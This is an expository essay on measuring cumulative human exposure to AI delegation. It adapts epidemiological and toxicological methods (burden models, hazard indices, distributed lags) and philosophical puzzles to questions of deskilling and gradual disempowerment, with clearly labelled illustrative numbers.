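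It is also unclear whether to count people's hours or agents' hours. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Output that nobody reads may contain a lot of delegated judgment, but it adds nothing to a person's hours. Counting agents' hours instead can overstate exposure, because those hours can include idle time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80 percent of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a human.

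Counting prompts or actions does not solve the problem. In the study of 400,000 sessions, Claude took about five actions in response to a typical prompt from a novice and about twelve in response to one from an expert. The experts' sessions were also about twice as likely to end in verifiable success. More actions per prompt can therefore be a sign that the user knows exactly what to ask for.

### Equal totals, unequal burdens

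Adding up even a good measure of intensity can be misleading. Suppose one worker delegates 10 percent of her decisions for 200 weeks and another delegates all of his for 20 weeks. Both total 20 decision-weeks, but if people recover from delegation, the first worker has had much longer to do so.

One way to allow for recovery is to keep a running burden, meaning the accumulated effect that has not yet faded. If 5 percent of it fades each week, the burden in week t is

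Bₜ = 0.95 × Bₜ₋₁ + Eₜ

where Eₜ is the share of decisions delegated that week and the burden starts at zero. The first worker's burden rises until the weekly fading cancels the weekly addition, which happens at 0.1 ÷ 0.05 = 2.0. The second worker's burden is still climbing when he stops, at about 12.8. Equal totals have produced burdens that differ by a factor of more than six.

The result depends heavily on the fading rate. These figures, like the 5 percent, are illustrations:

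| Faded each week | 10% delegated for 200 weeks | 100% delegated for 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1% | 8.7 | 18.2 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 12.8 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 4.9 |

The first row is a simple total, where nothing fades. The comparison also depends on when the burden is measured. At 5 percent fading, the second worker's burden drops below 2.0 about 37 weeks after he stops delegating, and from then on the slow, steady delegator has the higher burden.

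Epidemiologists make a similar allowance for asbestos, because the lungs gradually clear the fibres. In the model that Liu, Shaddick and Zidek describe, each past exposure has the weight

(1 − e^(−λu)) ÷ λ

where u is the time since the exposure and λ is the rate at which fibres leave the lungs. This weight grows with time, which looks odd for something that is fading. The reason is that it measures how long the fibres have spent in the lung altogether, and a fibre adds to that total until it leaves.

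By the same logic, each decision-week in the example eventually contributes 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 burden-weeks. Both workers end up with 400 burden-weeks once the burden has faded, so they are equal again. The current burden is the better measure if the concern is what a worker could do on the day the software fails, while the sum over time is better if the concern is all the poor decisions made while the worker was out of practice.

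Nobody has estimated a fading rate for reliance on AI. The Norwegian colonoscopy study found no clear loss after the doctors stopped using AI, which could mean that they recovered quickly or that there was no effect to recover from. The recurrence may also have the wrong form, because it assumes people recover at the same rate whatever they are doing, whereas a skill probably comes back through practice. If people recovered only in proportion to the decisions they still made themselves, the second worker would not recover at all during his 20 weeks, and his burden would reach the full 20. The first worker's burden would hardly change, at about 2.2.

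### Occupational exposure scores

The closest equivalent to a job-exposure matrix for AI is a set of scores for occupations. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues rated thousands of work tasks by whether a language model could at least double the speed of the task. A task scored 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. In March 2026, Anthropic combined these ratings with records of what people do with Claude into a measure called observed exposure.

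A task counts towards observed exposure if a language model could in theory speed it up and Claude's records contain enough work-related use for that task. Tasks that Claude does automatically get full weight, and tasks where it assists a person get half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by how much time workers spend on each. Language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but Claude covered only 33 percent. Computer programmers had the highest score, at 75 percent, and data entry workers scored 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, scored zero because their tasks appeared too rarely in the data.

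These scores would be a reasonable starting point for ranking jobs, but they lack the time dimension of a job-exposure matrix. The silica matrix gives the same job different values in different periods. Calculating a programmer's total exposure since 2023 would require a score for each year, and the feasibility ratings still reflect the models of early 2023. The records also come from one company, so a cook who asks a rival chatbot for advice every day counts as unexposed.

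AI can also speed up work without taking over the judgment involved. Eloundou and colleagues gave the highest rating to authorising repeat prescriptions and giving pharmacies information about them, but a pharmacist could use AI to do the paperwork in half the time and still make every decision. The scores don't account for stakes either, because they weight tasks by hours, and a worker's most important decision of the week may take ten minutes.

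In a survey linked to the June edition of the Economic Index, about 9,700 Claude users estimated how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their estimates were generally higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure, although occupations that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the others. Computing and mathematical workers made up about 30 percent of respondents but only 4 percent of US employment, so the estimates don't represent the workforce as a whole.

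### The Economic Index

The Economic Index comes closer to measuring delegation itself. Since January 2026 it has measured how much autonomy people give Claude, and the June edition reports this for each kind of output on a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Translations and calculations score low because the request largely determines the answer, while websites and games score high because Claude has to choose among many possibilities. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat and Cowork, and about two-thirds of that gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code on the same kind of task.

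Adding these scores up would be a mistake. Ten sessions with no autonomy would total 10, the same as two sessions with extreme autonomy. Subtracting 1 from every score would fix the zero point, but there would still be no reason to think the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

Trends in the index are hard to interpret because people move between products. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that the share of directive conversations, in which the user hands over a complete task, had risen from 27 to 39 percent. By February 2026, according to the March 2026 edition, the chat product had shifted slightly back towards use in which Claude assists. Over the same months, coding tasks were moving from chat to more automated software that connects to Claude directly. Someone who followed only the chat figures could conclude that people were taking back control, when the most heavily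 delegated work had moved to other software.

The biggest omission is a record of each person's AI use over time. The study that attributed decisions to users or Claude covered about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two sessions per person. It also excluded sessions in which no person took part. According to the study, these make up a substantial share of activity, and they are presumably where people delegate most. For the June survey, researchers linked each respondent to up to 20 sessions over a few weeks. With consent, they could use the same method to follow people for years and calculate a measure of cumulative exposure, similar to pack-years for smoking.

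### Automatic approval and interruption

The most detailed evidence on override comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval and let it run. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

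Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users have changed how they supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and a count of automatic approvals alone would not have shown it, so a rise in automatic approval is weak evidence that people have stopped paying attention.

The interruptions are not very strong evidence that experienced users are still paying attention, though. If their turns contained twice as many actions as beginners' turns, interrupting 9 percent of them would mean slightly fewer interruptions per action than beginners made by interrupting 5 percent. In addition, 17 percent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which has little to do with oversight. The study also does not show how many of Claude's mistakes users let through, which a planted-error test would measure.

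The comparison is also between different people. The study covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025 and appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. They may have been keen to delegate from the start. The March edition of the index found roughly the opposite pattern in the chat product, where people who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to hand over whole tasks. The data didn't include people who had tried Claude and given up, so neither study establishes how experience affects a given person.

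Anthropic could see only single actions by other companies' agents that run on Claude, and could not reliably link them into sessions. Claude rated nearly a million of these actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. About 73 percent appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. The risk ratings are one of the few large-scale attempts to measure stakes. But the researchers treat both ratings as useful for comparing actions, not as absolute quantities, and some of the actions rated riskiest were probably security tests with nothing at stake.

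### When measurement error hides an effect

All these measures contain errors, and random errors tend to make a real effect look smaller. Suppose each additional decision-week lowers an officer's score on a skills test by 0.5 points. Researchers can't observe her true exposure, so they use an estimate that is sometimes too high and sometimes too low:

measured exposure = true exposure + random error

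The reliability of the estimate is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people. If true exposure has a variance of 6 and the error adds 4, reliability is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. The slope that researchers would find, on average, is

0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 points per decision-week.

This happens because the errors spread the exposure estimates further apart without affecting anyone's test score. Some officers who appear heavily exposed actually had average exposure that was overestimated, and their ordinary scores flatten the slope. The effect also becomes harder to detect, so a study would need about two-thirds more people to have the same chance of finding it. If researchers know the reliability, for instance from measuring some officers twice, they can recover the true slope by dividing 0.3 by 0.6, but this does not restore the lost precision.

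A job-exposure matrix assigns everyone in a job that job's average exposure, although their true exposures vary around it. This produces a different kind of error, which epidemiologists call Berkson error. If the averages are right, the error makes the estimated slope of a straight-line relationship less precise but doesn't bias it. A study that used occupational AI scores might therefore distort the slope less than one that asked workers to estimate their own exposure, even though the scores don't capture differences between workers in the same job.

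A larger sample does not correct errors that lean in one direction. If a matrix recorded only half of everyone's exposure, perhaps because it covered one company's products, a true slope of 0.5 would appear as 1.0. The autonomy study has a known error of this kind. In a manual check of Claude's classifications, the "no human involved" labels were nearly always correct, but some actions labeled as involving a human did not. The true share of actions with a human involved is therefore probably below 73 percent.

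Measurement error can also exaggerate an effect if the error depends on the outcome. An officer who has just failed a skills test may look for a reason and overestimate how much she used the AI, while a colleague who passed may underestimate his use. Usage logs would prevent this, but they would not help with a badly measured confounder, such as workload. Overworked officers may delegate more to the AI and do worse on the test because they are tired. If the office records workload only as "normal" or "high", adjusting for it removes only part of its influence, and the remainder looks like an effect of AI.

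## Combined effects of small exposures

A pack-year total covers one person's exposure to one substance, but a benefits claimant may be exposed to AI from several sources. The benefits office, landlord, bank and employer may each have automated a little, and each might be able to show that its own change made no noticeable difference. Philosophers have asked whether a serious harm can consist entirely of contributions like these, and toxicologists have tested a version of the idea in the laboratory.

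### The harmless torturers

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) imagines a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns the switch on one victim's instrument a thousand times, until the pain is severe. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on every instrument. The victims end up in the same pain, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Sanchez's *Harrassment, Racism, & “Harmless Torturers”* (2014) applies the case to everyday life, where a remark that seems trivial to the speaker may be the twentieth the listener has heard that day.

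Someone who concludes that the torturers did nothing wrong must assume both that an act harms nobody if nobody can perceive its effect, and that an act that harms nobody can't be wrong because of its effects. Parfit rejects both premises. Pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, and an act that does no harm alone may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. *Reasons and Persons* treats ignoring such sets as an error in moral arithmetic, and *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) examines that error at length.

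Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that people should not ignore such acts but finds Parfit's main arguments for this highly questionable, including the one about unnoticeable pain. One objection to that argument is that pain is a feeling, so it is odd to say it got worse without feeling worse. But if none of the thousand turns had made any difference, the victims would feel nothing at the end. This dispute matters less for AI because agency is not a feeling. A claimant can lose access to the only official who could reverse a decision and not feel any different.

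### The self-torturer

In Parfit's case the harm falls on other people. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, described someone who harms himself. He wears a device that can pass a painful electric current through his body, with a dial that starts at 0. He may turn it up one setting at a time but never back down. In White's (2017) account, each advance pays him $10,000, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so every step looks worth taking. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would give back all the money to return to 0.

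He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000, so his preferences are circular. Quinn accepted this and argued that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will always look better when he gets there. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, start by observing that some projects, such as living without serious pain, are never completed at a definite moment. No single step ruins this project, so the man may take any particular step, but he must stop before the project has failed.

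Other philosophers think he misjudges some of the steps. If he would pay more than $10 million to undo all thousand steps, then on average each one costs him more than the $10,000 he earns from it, so at least one must be a bad bargain even if he can't tell which. This argument is persuasive, but it assumes that the costs of the steps can be added up in dollars and that a dollar is worth as much to him at the end as at the start. He may part with money more easily once he has $10 million.

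Quinn's self-torturer is the better model for someone who hands an assistant one task after another, or for the benefits office, where every yearly step passed its trial. To measure the harm to the self-torturer, researchers should compare settings that are far apart, because comparing neighbouring ones will always favour another step. Parfit's torturers are the better model for the claimant who faces several automated institutions. Researchers have to add up what reaches each victim, because a study of any one torturer will find nothing.

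Neither case fits AI perfectly. Parfit's torturers know that the victims will suffer, whereas a bank that installs a chatbot may not know what the landlord has installed. Quinn's man can't turn back and hates where he ends up, while people can often relearn a skill and may be happy without it. Both philosophers also stipulate that the total is terrible. They show that a serious loss could consist of steps that are each unobjectionable, but whether AI's small effects add up to anything is an empirical question.

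### Eight weak oestrogens

Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002), in *Something from “Nothing”*, tested whether chemicals can have a combined effect at concentrations where each one alone appears to do nothing. They chose eight that weakly imitate the hormone oestrogen, including bisphenol A, which is used in some plastics, and genistein, which occurs in soya. They tested these on yeast with an added oestrogen receptor, so that the yeast gives a measurable response when a chemical activates the receptor.

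For each chemical, the researchers found the highest concentration at which the test detected no effect, called the no observed effect concentration. They then mixed all eight at concentrations below these levels, in proportions that kept any one chemical from dominating the result. With each chemical at half its no observed effect concentration, the mixture produced up to 40 percent of the yeast's maximum response.

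Silva and colleagues compared this result with several predictions. Effect summation adds the separate effects, while independent action combines them the way one combines the probabilities of unrelated events. Both predicted far too small an effect. Concentration addition adjusts each chemical's dose for its potency, adds the doses, and works out the effect of the total. Its predictions agreed very well with the experiment.

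An invented example shows why the order matters. Suppose that eight equally potent chemicals all have the same effect at dose d:

Effect = d² ÷ (1 + d²)

At a dose of 0.1, each chemical has an effect of about 1 percent, which an experiment could easily miss. Adding eight such effects gives 8 percent. But if the chemicals act like a single substance, the total dose is 0.8 and the effect is 0.64 ÷ 1.64, or 39 percent. At low doses on this curve, the effect rises faster than the dose, so adding the separate effects leaves out most of the combined effect.

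The finding has held up fairly well. A project for the UK's Food Standards Agency tested more than 50 mixtures of up to 31 chemicals and found that concentration addition could generally predict the results. In *Anti-androgenic chemicals as a class of related substances with cumulative toxicological effects* (2022), the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund describes a rat study that combined 15 chemicals that block male hormones, each at a dose too low to do observable harm by itself. Six kinds of damage still appeared at half the mixture's strength, and one appeared even at a fifteenth.

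Silva and colleagues' results don't show that every combination of trace chemicals has an effect. They chose substances that act on the same receptor, and experiments like theirs often use higher concentrations than people encounter. ATSDR, a US federal agency that assesses health risks at polluted sites, generally considers a significant combined effect unlikely if every exposure is below a tenth of the level at which harm becomes observable.

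The experiment's most useful lesson for AI research is that "no observed effect" means only that a particular test did not detect one. A small or insensitive test can miss effects at doses where a better test would detect them. Five studies could each report that a different AI tool has no significant effect on officers' skills, even though officers who use all five tools lose a good deal of skill.

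### The hazard index

Regulators rarely have data on the exact mixture that people encounter, so they often use a simpler calculation called the hazard index. They divide each exposure by its reference level, an amount they regard as safe, and add the results:

Hazard index = E₁/R₁ + E₂/R₂ + … + Eₙ/Rₙ

The index divides each exposure by its reference level and adds the results. Five exposures, each at 0.3 of its reference level, give an index of 1.5. Each would pass a separate check, but together they exceed 1, the point at which regulators look more closely. An index of 1.5 does not mean that anyone is ill, or that the harm is 50 percent greater than at 1.

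Reference levels usually include a margin of safety. In ATSDR's example of diesel exhaust, the Environmental Protection Agency started from a concentration of 460 micrograms per cubic metre, which caused no lung inflammation in rats. It converted this to a human equivalent, divided it by 3 for remaining differences between rats and people, and then by 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. The resulting reference level was 5 micrograms per cubic metre.

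Adding exposures in this way makes most sense when they cause the same effect by the same mechanism. As a first check, regulators also add exposures to chemicals that damage the same organ by different mechanisms, but they normally calculate separate indices for separate organs. For chemicals that act independently, EPA recommends adding the risks instead of the exposures. If one chemical gives a person a 1 percent chance of liver disease and another gives a 2 percent chance of kidney disease, the chance of getting at least one is just under 3 percent. If two independent exposures each carry no risk, their combined risk is also zero, even if their hazard index is 1.8.

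### Addition and interaction

The eight oestrogens had the combined effect that concentration addition predicted, though people often describe such mixtures as synergistic. EPA defines an interaction as a response greater than addition would predict (synergism) or smaller (antagonism). The same yeast results would have looked strongly synergistic if judged against independent action, so a claim of interaction means little unless the researcher states which kind of addition was used for comparison.

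Large interactions seem to be uncommon. ATSDR's review of laboratory studies found that departures from addition were generally less than fivefold, in either direction. In an early study of 43 pairs of organophosphorus insecticides, 21 pairs were about as deadly as addition predicted, 18 were less deadly and four were more deadly. In 1996 a research team reported very strong synergism between pairs of oestrogenic pesticides, but other laboratories could not reproduce it and the team withdrew the paper.

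Researchers could test for interaction at the benefits office by randomly giving officers an AI drafting tool, an AI sorting tool, both or neither for six months. All the officers would then assess claims without AI. Suppose that officers who had neither tool score 80 on average, those who had the drafting tool score 76 and those who had the sorting tool score 74. If the effects simply add up, officers who had both would score 70. A score of 60 would indicate synergism, perhaps because officers with only one tool kept practising the skills that the other tool replaced. A score of 75 would indicate antagonism.

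Such a trial needs roughly four times as many officers to detect an interaction as it would to detect an average effect of the same size. That may be more than any one office employs, in which case several offices would have to take part.

### Do losses in one system cause losses in another?

Kulveit and colleagues assume that a loss of human influence in the economy, the state or culture weakens it in the others. This is a stronger claim than saying that separate effects add up or interact. Toxicology provides little evidence for it, because bisphenol A in a mixture does not produce more genistein, so the claim needs evidence of its own.

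*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how decline in the economy, politics or culture might spread to the other two. Economic power pays for political campaigns and controls media, regulation determines which industries make money, and culture shapes both what people buy and which policies they will accept. These links are real, but they are older than AI and can also spread improvements. For example, a union that wins higher wages has more to spend on campaigns.

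*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* uses the example of organised crime taking over a city. The gang intimidates witnesses and corrupts the police, and each success makes the next one easier because fewer people can resist. The analogy is clearest where AI weakens whoever is supposed to correct its mistakes, for instance if an office automates the handling of claims and then of appeals.

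Sahoo proposes a sequence that begins with culture. People form their values through culture, so a culture that no longer serves them produces bad politics, which produces bad economic regulation, which speeds up AI adoption and damages culture further. As evidence, Sahoo cites the effects of social media algorithms on political discourse and elections. Researchers disagree about how large those effects are, and even large effects would support only the link from culture to politics.

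Losing economic power can also provoke people into using their political power, the kind of feedback that Jedlička finds missing from such accounts. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Resistance doesn't guarantee recovery, since the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived, but leaving it out of a model builds part of the conclusion into the assumptions.

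A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much the total loss of influence depends on whether losses reinforce each other or provoke resistance. Suppose people lose 2 points of influence a year over the economy and 2 over the state, each on a scale of 100. If the losses reinforce each other, people also lose a tenth as much influence over each system as they had lost over the other by the start of the year. If people resist, they regain that amount instead.

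| Link between the systems | Loss in each after 3 years | Loss in each after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 20.0 |
| Reinforcement | 6.6 | 31.9 |
| Resistance | 5.4 | 13.0 |

After ten years the outcomes are very different. After three, they are within about a point of each other, which is probably too close for any existing indicator to separate. With longer records, researchers could look for the following patterns:

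| Pattern | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| Independence | A fall in one system predicts no later change in the others, once researchers account for shared causes |
| Addition | Losses in two systems both weaken the same outcome, such as how far policy follows votes, and places with both losses show the sum of the two effects |
| Reinforcement | A fall in one system leads to a further fall in another, and the reverse also happens |
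| Resistance | A fall in one system leads to a rise in another |

The main difficulty is that AI may spread through companies, media and government in the same years, so people's influence over all three could fall together even if none of them affects the others. A change that initially affected only one system would be more informative. For example, if courts in some regions blocked companies from automating certain jobs, researchers could check whether voters there kept more influence over policy than voters elsewhere.

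Sahoo's order of events can also be tested. If it is right, cultural influence should fall before political influence, and political influence should fall furthest where culture had already changed most. Timing alone would be weak evidence because indicators respond at different speeds. Statisticians publish income figures every quarter, while a change in how closely laws follow public opinion may take a decade to show.

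Political scientists have found a similar kind of reinforcement, though in a beneficial direction. Coppedge, Zaytsev and Kuskova (2026), in *Forecast-Necessary Causal Discovery for Nonlinear Political Panel Data*, analysed data on 113 countries from 1900 to 2001. Their model predicts each of 18 changing features of a country, such as its level of democracy or the strength of its civil society, from the previous eight years of data on the others. They test whether a link matters by removing it and checking whether the forecasts get worse.

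Civil society and the rule of law helped to predict later democracy, and democracy helped to predict later levels of both. A conventional linear model of the same data missed the effect of democracy on the other two. One reason is that some of the effects are strong in less democratic countries and level off in more democratic ones, so a single average hides them. A researcher who used only a linear model to study AI might therefore miss this kind of mutual reinforcement.

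Coppedge and colleagues do not treat a link that improves forecasts as proof of causation. The levelling off may also be partly an artefact, because the democracy scores have a maximum and compress differences near the top. If the levelling off is real, small early losses in a well-established democracy might have little effect on its other institutions, and a reassuring result in the first years would not rule out reinforcement later. The data on AI cover far too short a period for this method. ChatGPT has existed for about four years, half the period that the model uses for a single prediction.

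### What is 0.3 of AI?

Suppose a claimant deals with five automated institutions and an assessor scores each exposure at 0.3 of its reference level, for a hazard index of 1.5. Nobody has established what those reference levels should be. If the assessor doubled all five, the index would fall to 0.75 and no longer indicate a problem, although the claimant's situation had not changed. The choice of reference levels would determine the result, much as the choice of weights does in Sahoo's index.

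Researchers might eventually set a reference level for one skill in one job. They could randomly assign officers to delegate different shares of their claims to AI for a year, then find the largest share that caused no measurable decline in the skill. That level would not apply to other jobs, and a small study would miss modest declines and so set the level too high.

AI's possible harms also lack a common unit. One might be a lower score on a skills test, another a longer wait for an appeal, and another a law that no longer changes when voters' views change. Toxicologists use separate indices for separate organs, and it would be sensible to group AI exposures in a similar way, by the outcome they affect. A drafting tool and a sorting tool may both weaken an officer's ability to assess claims, so it is reasonable to study them together, but there is no good reason to combine either with a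 bank's automated credit checks.

The hazard index also has no negative terms, so it cannot account for uses of AI that increase people's agency. Suppose automation cuts a claimant's chance of getting a wrong decision reversed from 40 to 25 percent, and an AI system that helps write appeals raises it to 35 percent. It makes sense to combine these changes into a net loss of five percentage points because both affect the same outcome for the same person. It would not make sense to offset the remaining loss with the time that officers save, or to apply the 35 percent to claimants who never use the appeals tool.

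An assessment can avoid much of this by measuring the combined effect directly. ATSDR prefers data on the actual mixture to a calculation from its ingredients. For AI, this could mean following a wrong decision through every automated system a claimant encounters and recording whether anyone corrects it. This wouldn't require scoring each exposure separately, but the result wouldn't show which system to change, and it could go out of date with the next software update. Similarly, ATSDR did not set a safe level for petrol, partly because its composition varies so much.

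Where the data are too poor for a calculation, EPA recommends a qualitative assessment that covers what is known about the mixture, its ingredients and their possible interactions. An assessor at the benefits office could do this with a short profile. The findings here are invented:

| Outcome | AI uses that affect it | Finding | Tested in combination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' skill without AI | Drafting, sorting | Lower than two years ago | No |
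| Claimants' success in correcting errors | Automated refusals, appeals tool | Lower overall, higher for users of the tool | Yes |
| Ministry's ability to change the rules | Supplier's software | Unknown | No |

A manager could act on the second row, for instance by helping more claimants use the appeals tool, without deciding how it compares with the first. The third row would show the ministry where it has no evidence, whereas a total score would have to omit that outcome or include a guess. If the ministry still wanted a single figure, the assessor could report how many outcomes had got worse, but a slightly slower appeal would then count the same as losing any right to appeal.

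## Harm that appears after a delay

A profile of the benefits office records only losses that have already appeared. If officers' skills take three years to fade, this year's profile reflects how the office used AI three years ago, when it probably used much less. Epidemiologists have the same problem with most cancers, and they have ways of estimating how much harm from past exposure is still to come.

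### Latency and lag

Latency is the delay between an exposure and the harm it causes. *Latency period*, a dictionary entry from the US National Cancer Institute, defines the delay as lasting until a person has symptoms. *Latent period (latency)*, from a glossary of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, adds a narrower meaning, the time from the start of a disease to its detection.

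Suppose an officer loses the ability to assess claims after two years with an AI system, but nobody notices until the system fails three years later. The latency is five years in the broad sense, counted from when she started using the system, and three in the narrow sense, counted from when she lost the ability. Earlier testing could shorten only the three years between the loss and its discovery. Researchers can rarely observe when a disease begins, so *In search of induction and latency periods* uses the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman's approach of trying a range of plausible delays.

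A lag is the time between a single exposure and its effect. A man who worked with asbestos from 1960 to 1980 and fell ill in 2000 had a latency of 40 years, measured from his first exposure. But each year's work had its own lag, from 40 years for the first to 20 for the last, and some years may have contributed more to his illness than others.

### Weighting the past

A distributed lag model spreads the effect of each exposure over the years that follow. Gasparrini and Leone (2014), in *Attributable risk from distributed lag models*, describe present risk as a weighted sum of the effects of past exposures:

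Risk in year t = f(xₜ) × w(0) + f(xₜ₋₁) × w(1) + … + f(xₜ₋L) × w(L)

Here xₜ₋₁ is the exposure one year earlier, and L is the longest lag the researchers consider. The function f converts an amount of exposure into an effect. In a non-linear model f can be a curve, so twice as much dust need not do twice as much harm. The weight w is how much an exposure counts after a given delay, whereas a pack-year total gives every year the same weight. In studies of death rates the sum is usually the logarithm of the relative risk, so two contributions that would each double the risk on their own quadruple it when combined.

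This formula uses the same timetable for large and small exposures, but their effects can last for different lengths of time. *Distributed lag non-linear models* (Gasparrini, Armstrong and Kenward, 2010) studied temperature and deaths in New York between 1987 and 2000. Moderate heat raised the death rate for up to three days, while extreme heat raised it for up to ten.

To allow for this, a model could use a table with temperatures down the side and lags across the top, where each cell holds the effect of that temperature after that many days. With 30 temperatures and lags from 0 to 30 days, the table has 930 cells, too many to estimate separately. A cross-basis fills in the table using fewer numbers. The researchers choose a few simple curves for how risk might change with temperature and a few for how it might change with lag. Multiplying each temperature curve by each lag curve gives a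 set of smooth surfaces that cover the table. A computer then works out how much of each surface to add to match the recorded deaths. The New York model used five curves for temperature and five for lag, so it needed 25 numbers instead of 930. Because the surfaces are smooth, a real jump in risk from one day to the next would appear as a gradual change.

### Asbestos in Italy

Asbestos causes nearly all cases of pleural mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs that patients seldom survive for long. Italy was one of the world's largest producers and users of asbestos. Its consumption per person peaked in the late 1970s and then fell sharply, and it banned asbestos in 1992. But deaths from the disease among Italian men kept rising, from 152 in 1970 to 960 in 2014.

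In *Effect of Asbestos Consumption on Malignant Pleural Mesothelioma in Italy*, Oddone, Bollon and colleagues (2021) used a distributed lag non-linear model to connect these deaths to past consumption. For men of each age in each year from 1970 to 2014, they reconstructed the previous 60 years of exposure from national consumption per person, counting only the years when the men were between 20 and 70. They had no reliable figures from before 1946, so they assumed that consumption in earlier years was at the 1946 level. They also assumed that exposure after the ban continued at 10 percent of its 1992 level, because much asbestos remained in buildings. To choose between versions of the model, they fitted each one to deaths up to 2004 and checked how well it predicted deaths from 2005 to 2014.

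In the version of the model that predicted best, the effect of an exposure grew for about 30 years and then declined. Exposures 20 to 40 years before death mattered most. The model predicted that male deaths would peak at 1,122 in 2021, 29 years after the ban, and fall to 344 in 2039. It predicted about 15,500 male deaths over the two decades from 2020.

Committed harm is harm that past exposure will still cause even if exposure stops today. Many of these deaths were already committed when Italy banned asbestos in 1992, but not all, since more than 70,000 workers were still exposed in the early 2000s. Oddone and colleagues halved and doubled the exposure they assumed after the ban, and the forecasts hardly changed. This suggests that most of the predicted deaths come from asbestos used before the ban. Anyone who judged the ban by the number of deaths 22 years later would have concluded that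 it had failed.

The forecast was roughly right at first. It implied about 5,000 male deaths between 2015 and 2019, and *Projecting future mortality risk of pleural mesothelioma in Italy (2020–2034)* (Sartore, Stoppa and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,732. According to *Mortality rates from asbestos-related diseases in Italy*, the disease killed 913 men in 2020 and contributed to the deaths of 75 more. This is well below the peak forecast for 2021, although Covid-19 may have killed some patients before the disease did.

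The later decline looks less certain. Sartore and colleagues expect 4,279 male deaths between 2030 and 2034, compared with about 3,500 in the earlier forecast. They think the asbestos still in buildings may be prolonging the epidemic. Their method extrapolates from deaths by age, period and year of birth and doesn't use consumption, so the difference in methods may explain part of the gap. In both forecasts, deaths fall much more slowly than consumption did.

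### How much of AI's effect would be visible?

The same arithmetic works for AI, though the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an office's exposure to AI doubles each year, from 1 to 16 over five years. Each year's exposure has no effect that year, then takes effect over the next four years, with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3.

| Year of exposure | Exposure | Weight now | Effect now |
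|---|---|---|---|
| Four years ago | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Three years ago | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Two years ago | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Last year | 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| This year | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **2.7** |

If the office froze its use at 16, the effect would eventually reach 16, because the weights add up to 1. Only about a sixth of that is visible now. Stopping altogether would not prevent the effect from getting worse for a while:

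| | Now | 1 year on | 2 years on | 3 years on | 4 years on | 5 years on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use stays at 16 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 9.2 | 13.6 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Use stops | 2.7 | 5.4 | 7.6 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 0 |

A manager who gave up AI because of an effect of 2.7 would see that effect more than triple over the next three years, and might well decide that giving up AI had been a mistake.

Gasparrini and Leone distinguish two ways of reading such a model. The backward reading shows which past exposures produced the present effect. In this example, this year's exposure is the largest but produced none of the present effect. The forward reading shows what an exposure will do later. This year's exposure of 16 will add 1.6, 3.2, 6.4 and 4.8 over the next four years. The forward reading is the relevant one for an office deciding whether to expand its use of AI.

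The example also assumes that each year's effect disappears after four years. If a loss were permanent, its weight would never return to zero, and stopping would only prevent further losses. If AI had no effect on agency, or a good one, there would be no committed harm to calculate, even if its use had grown quickly.

### How quickly skills fade

Nobody has estimated lag weights for AI, but research on skills gives a rough idea of the shortest delays. If the fall in the Polish colonoscopy study was a real loss of skill, it appeared within three months. The Norwegian study found no clear loss, so we can't be sure this lag exists.

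Researchers also disagree about how soon anyone would notice the loss. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, calls deskilling the most visible way that AI can harm learning, because people do worse on assessments they used to pass. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) argues that the loss may stay partly hidden while tasks are familiar and show only when conditions change. Both can be right, because an assessment will reveal the loss only if people take it without AI or if it includes problems the AI handles badly.

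Better AI could make the delay longer. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a version of the automation paradox, which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: as a system becomes more reliable, people need their own skills less often and also practise them less. If an office's software fails every five years instead of every month, the office may go five years without finding out whether its officers can cope.

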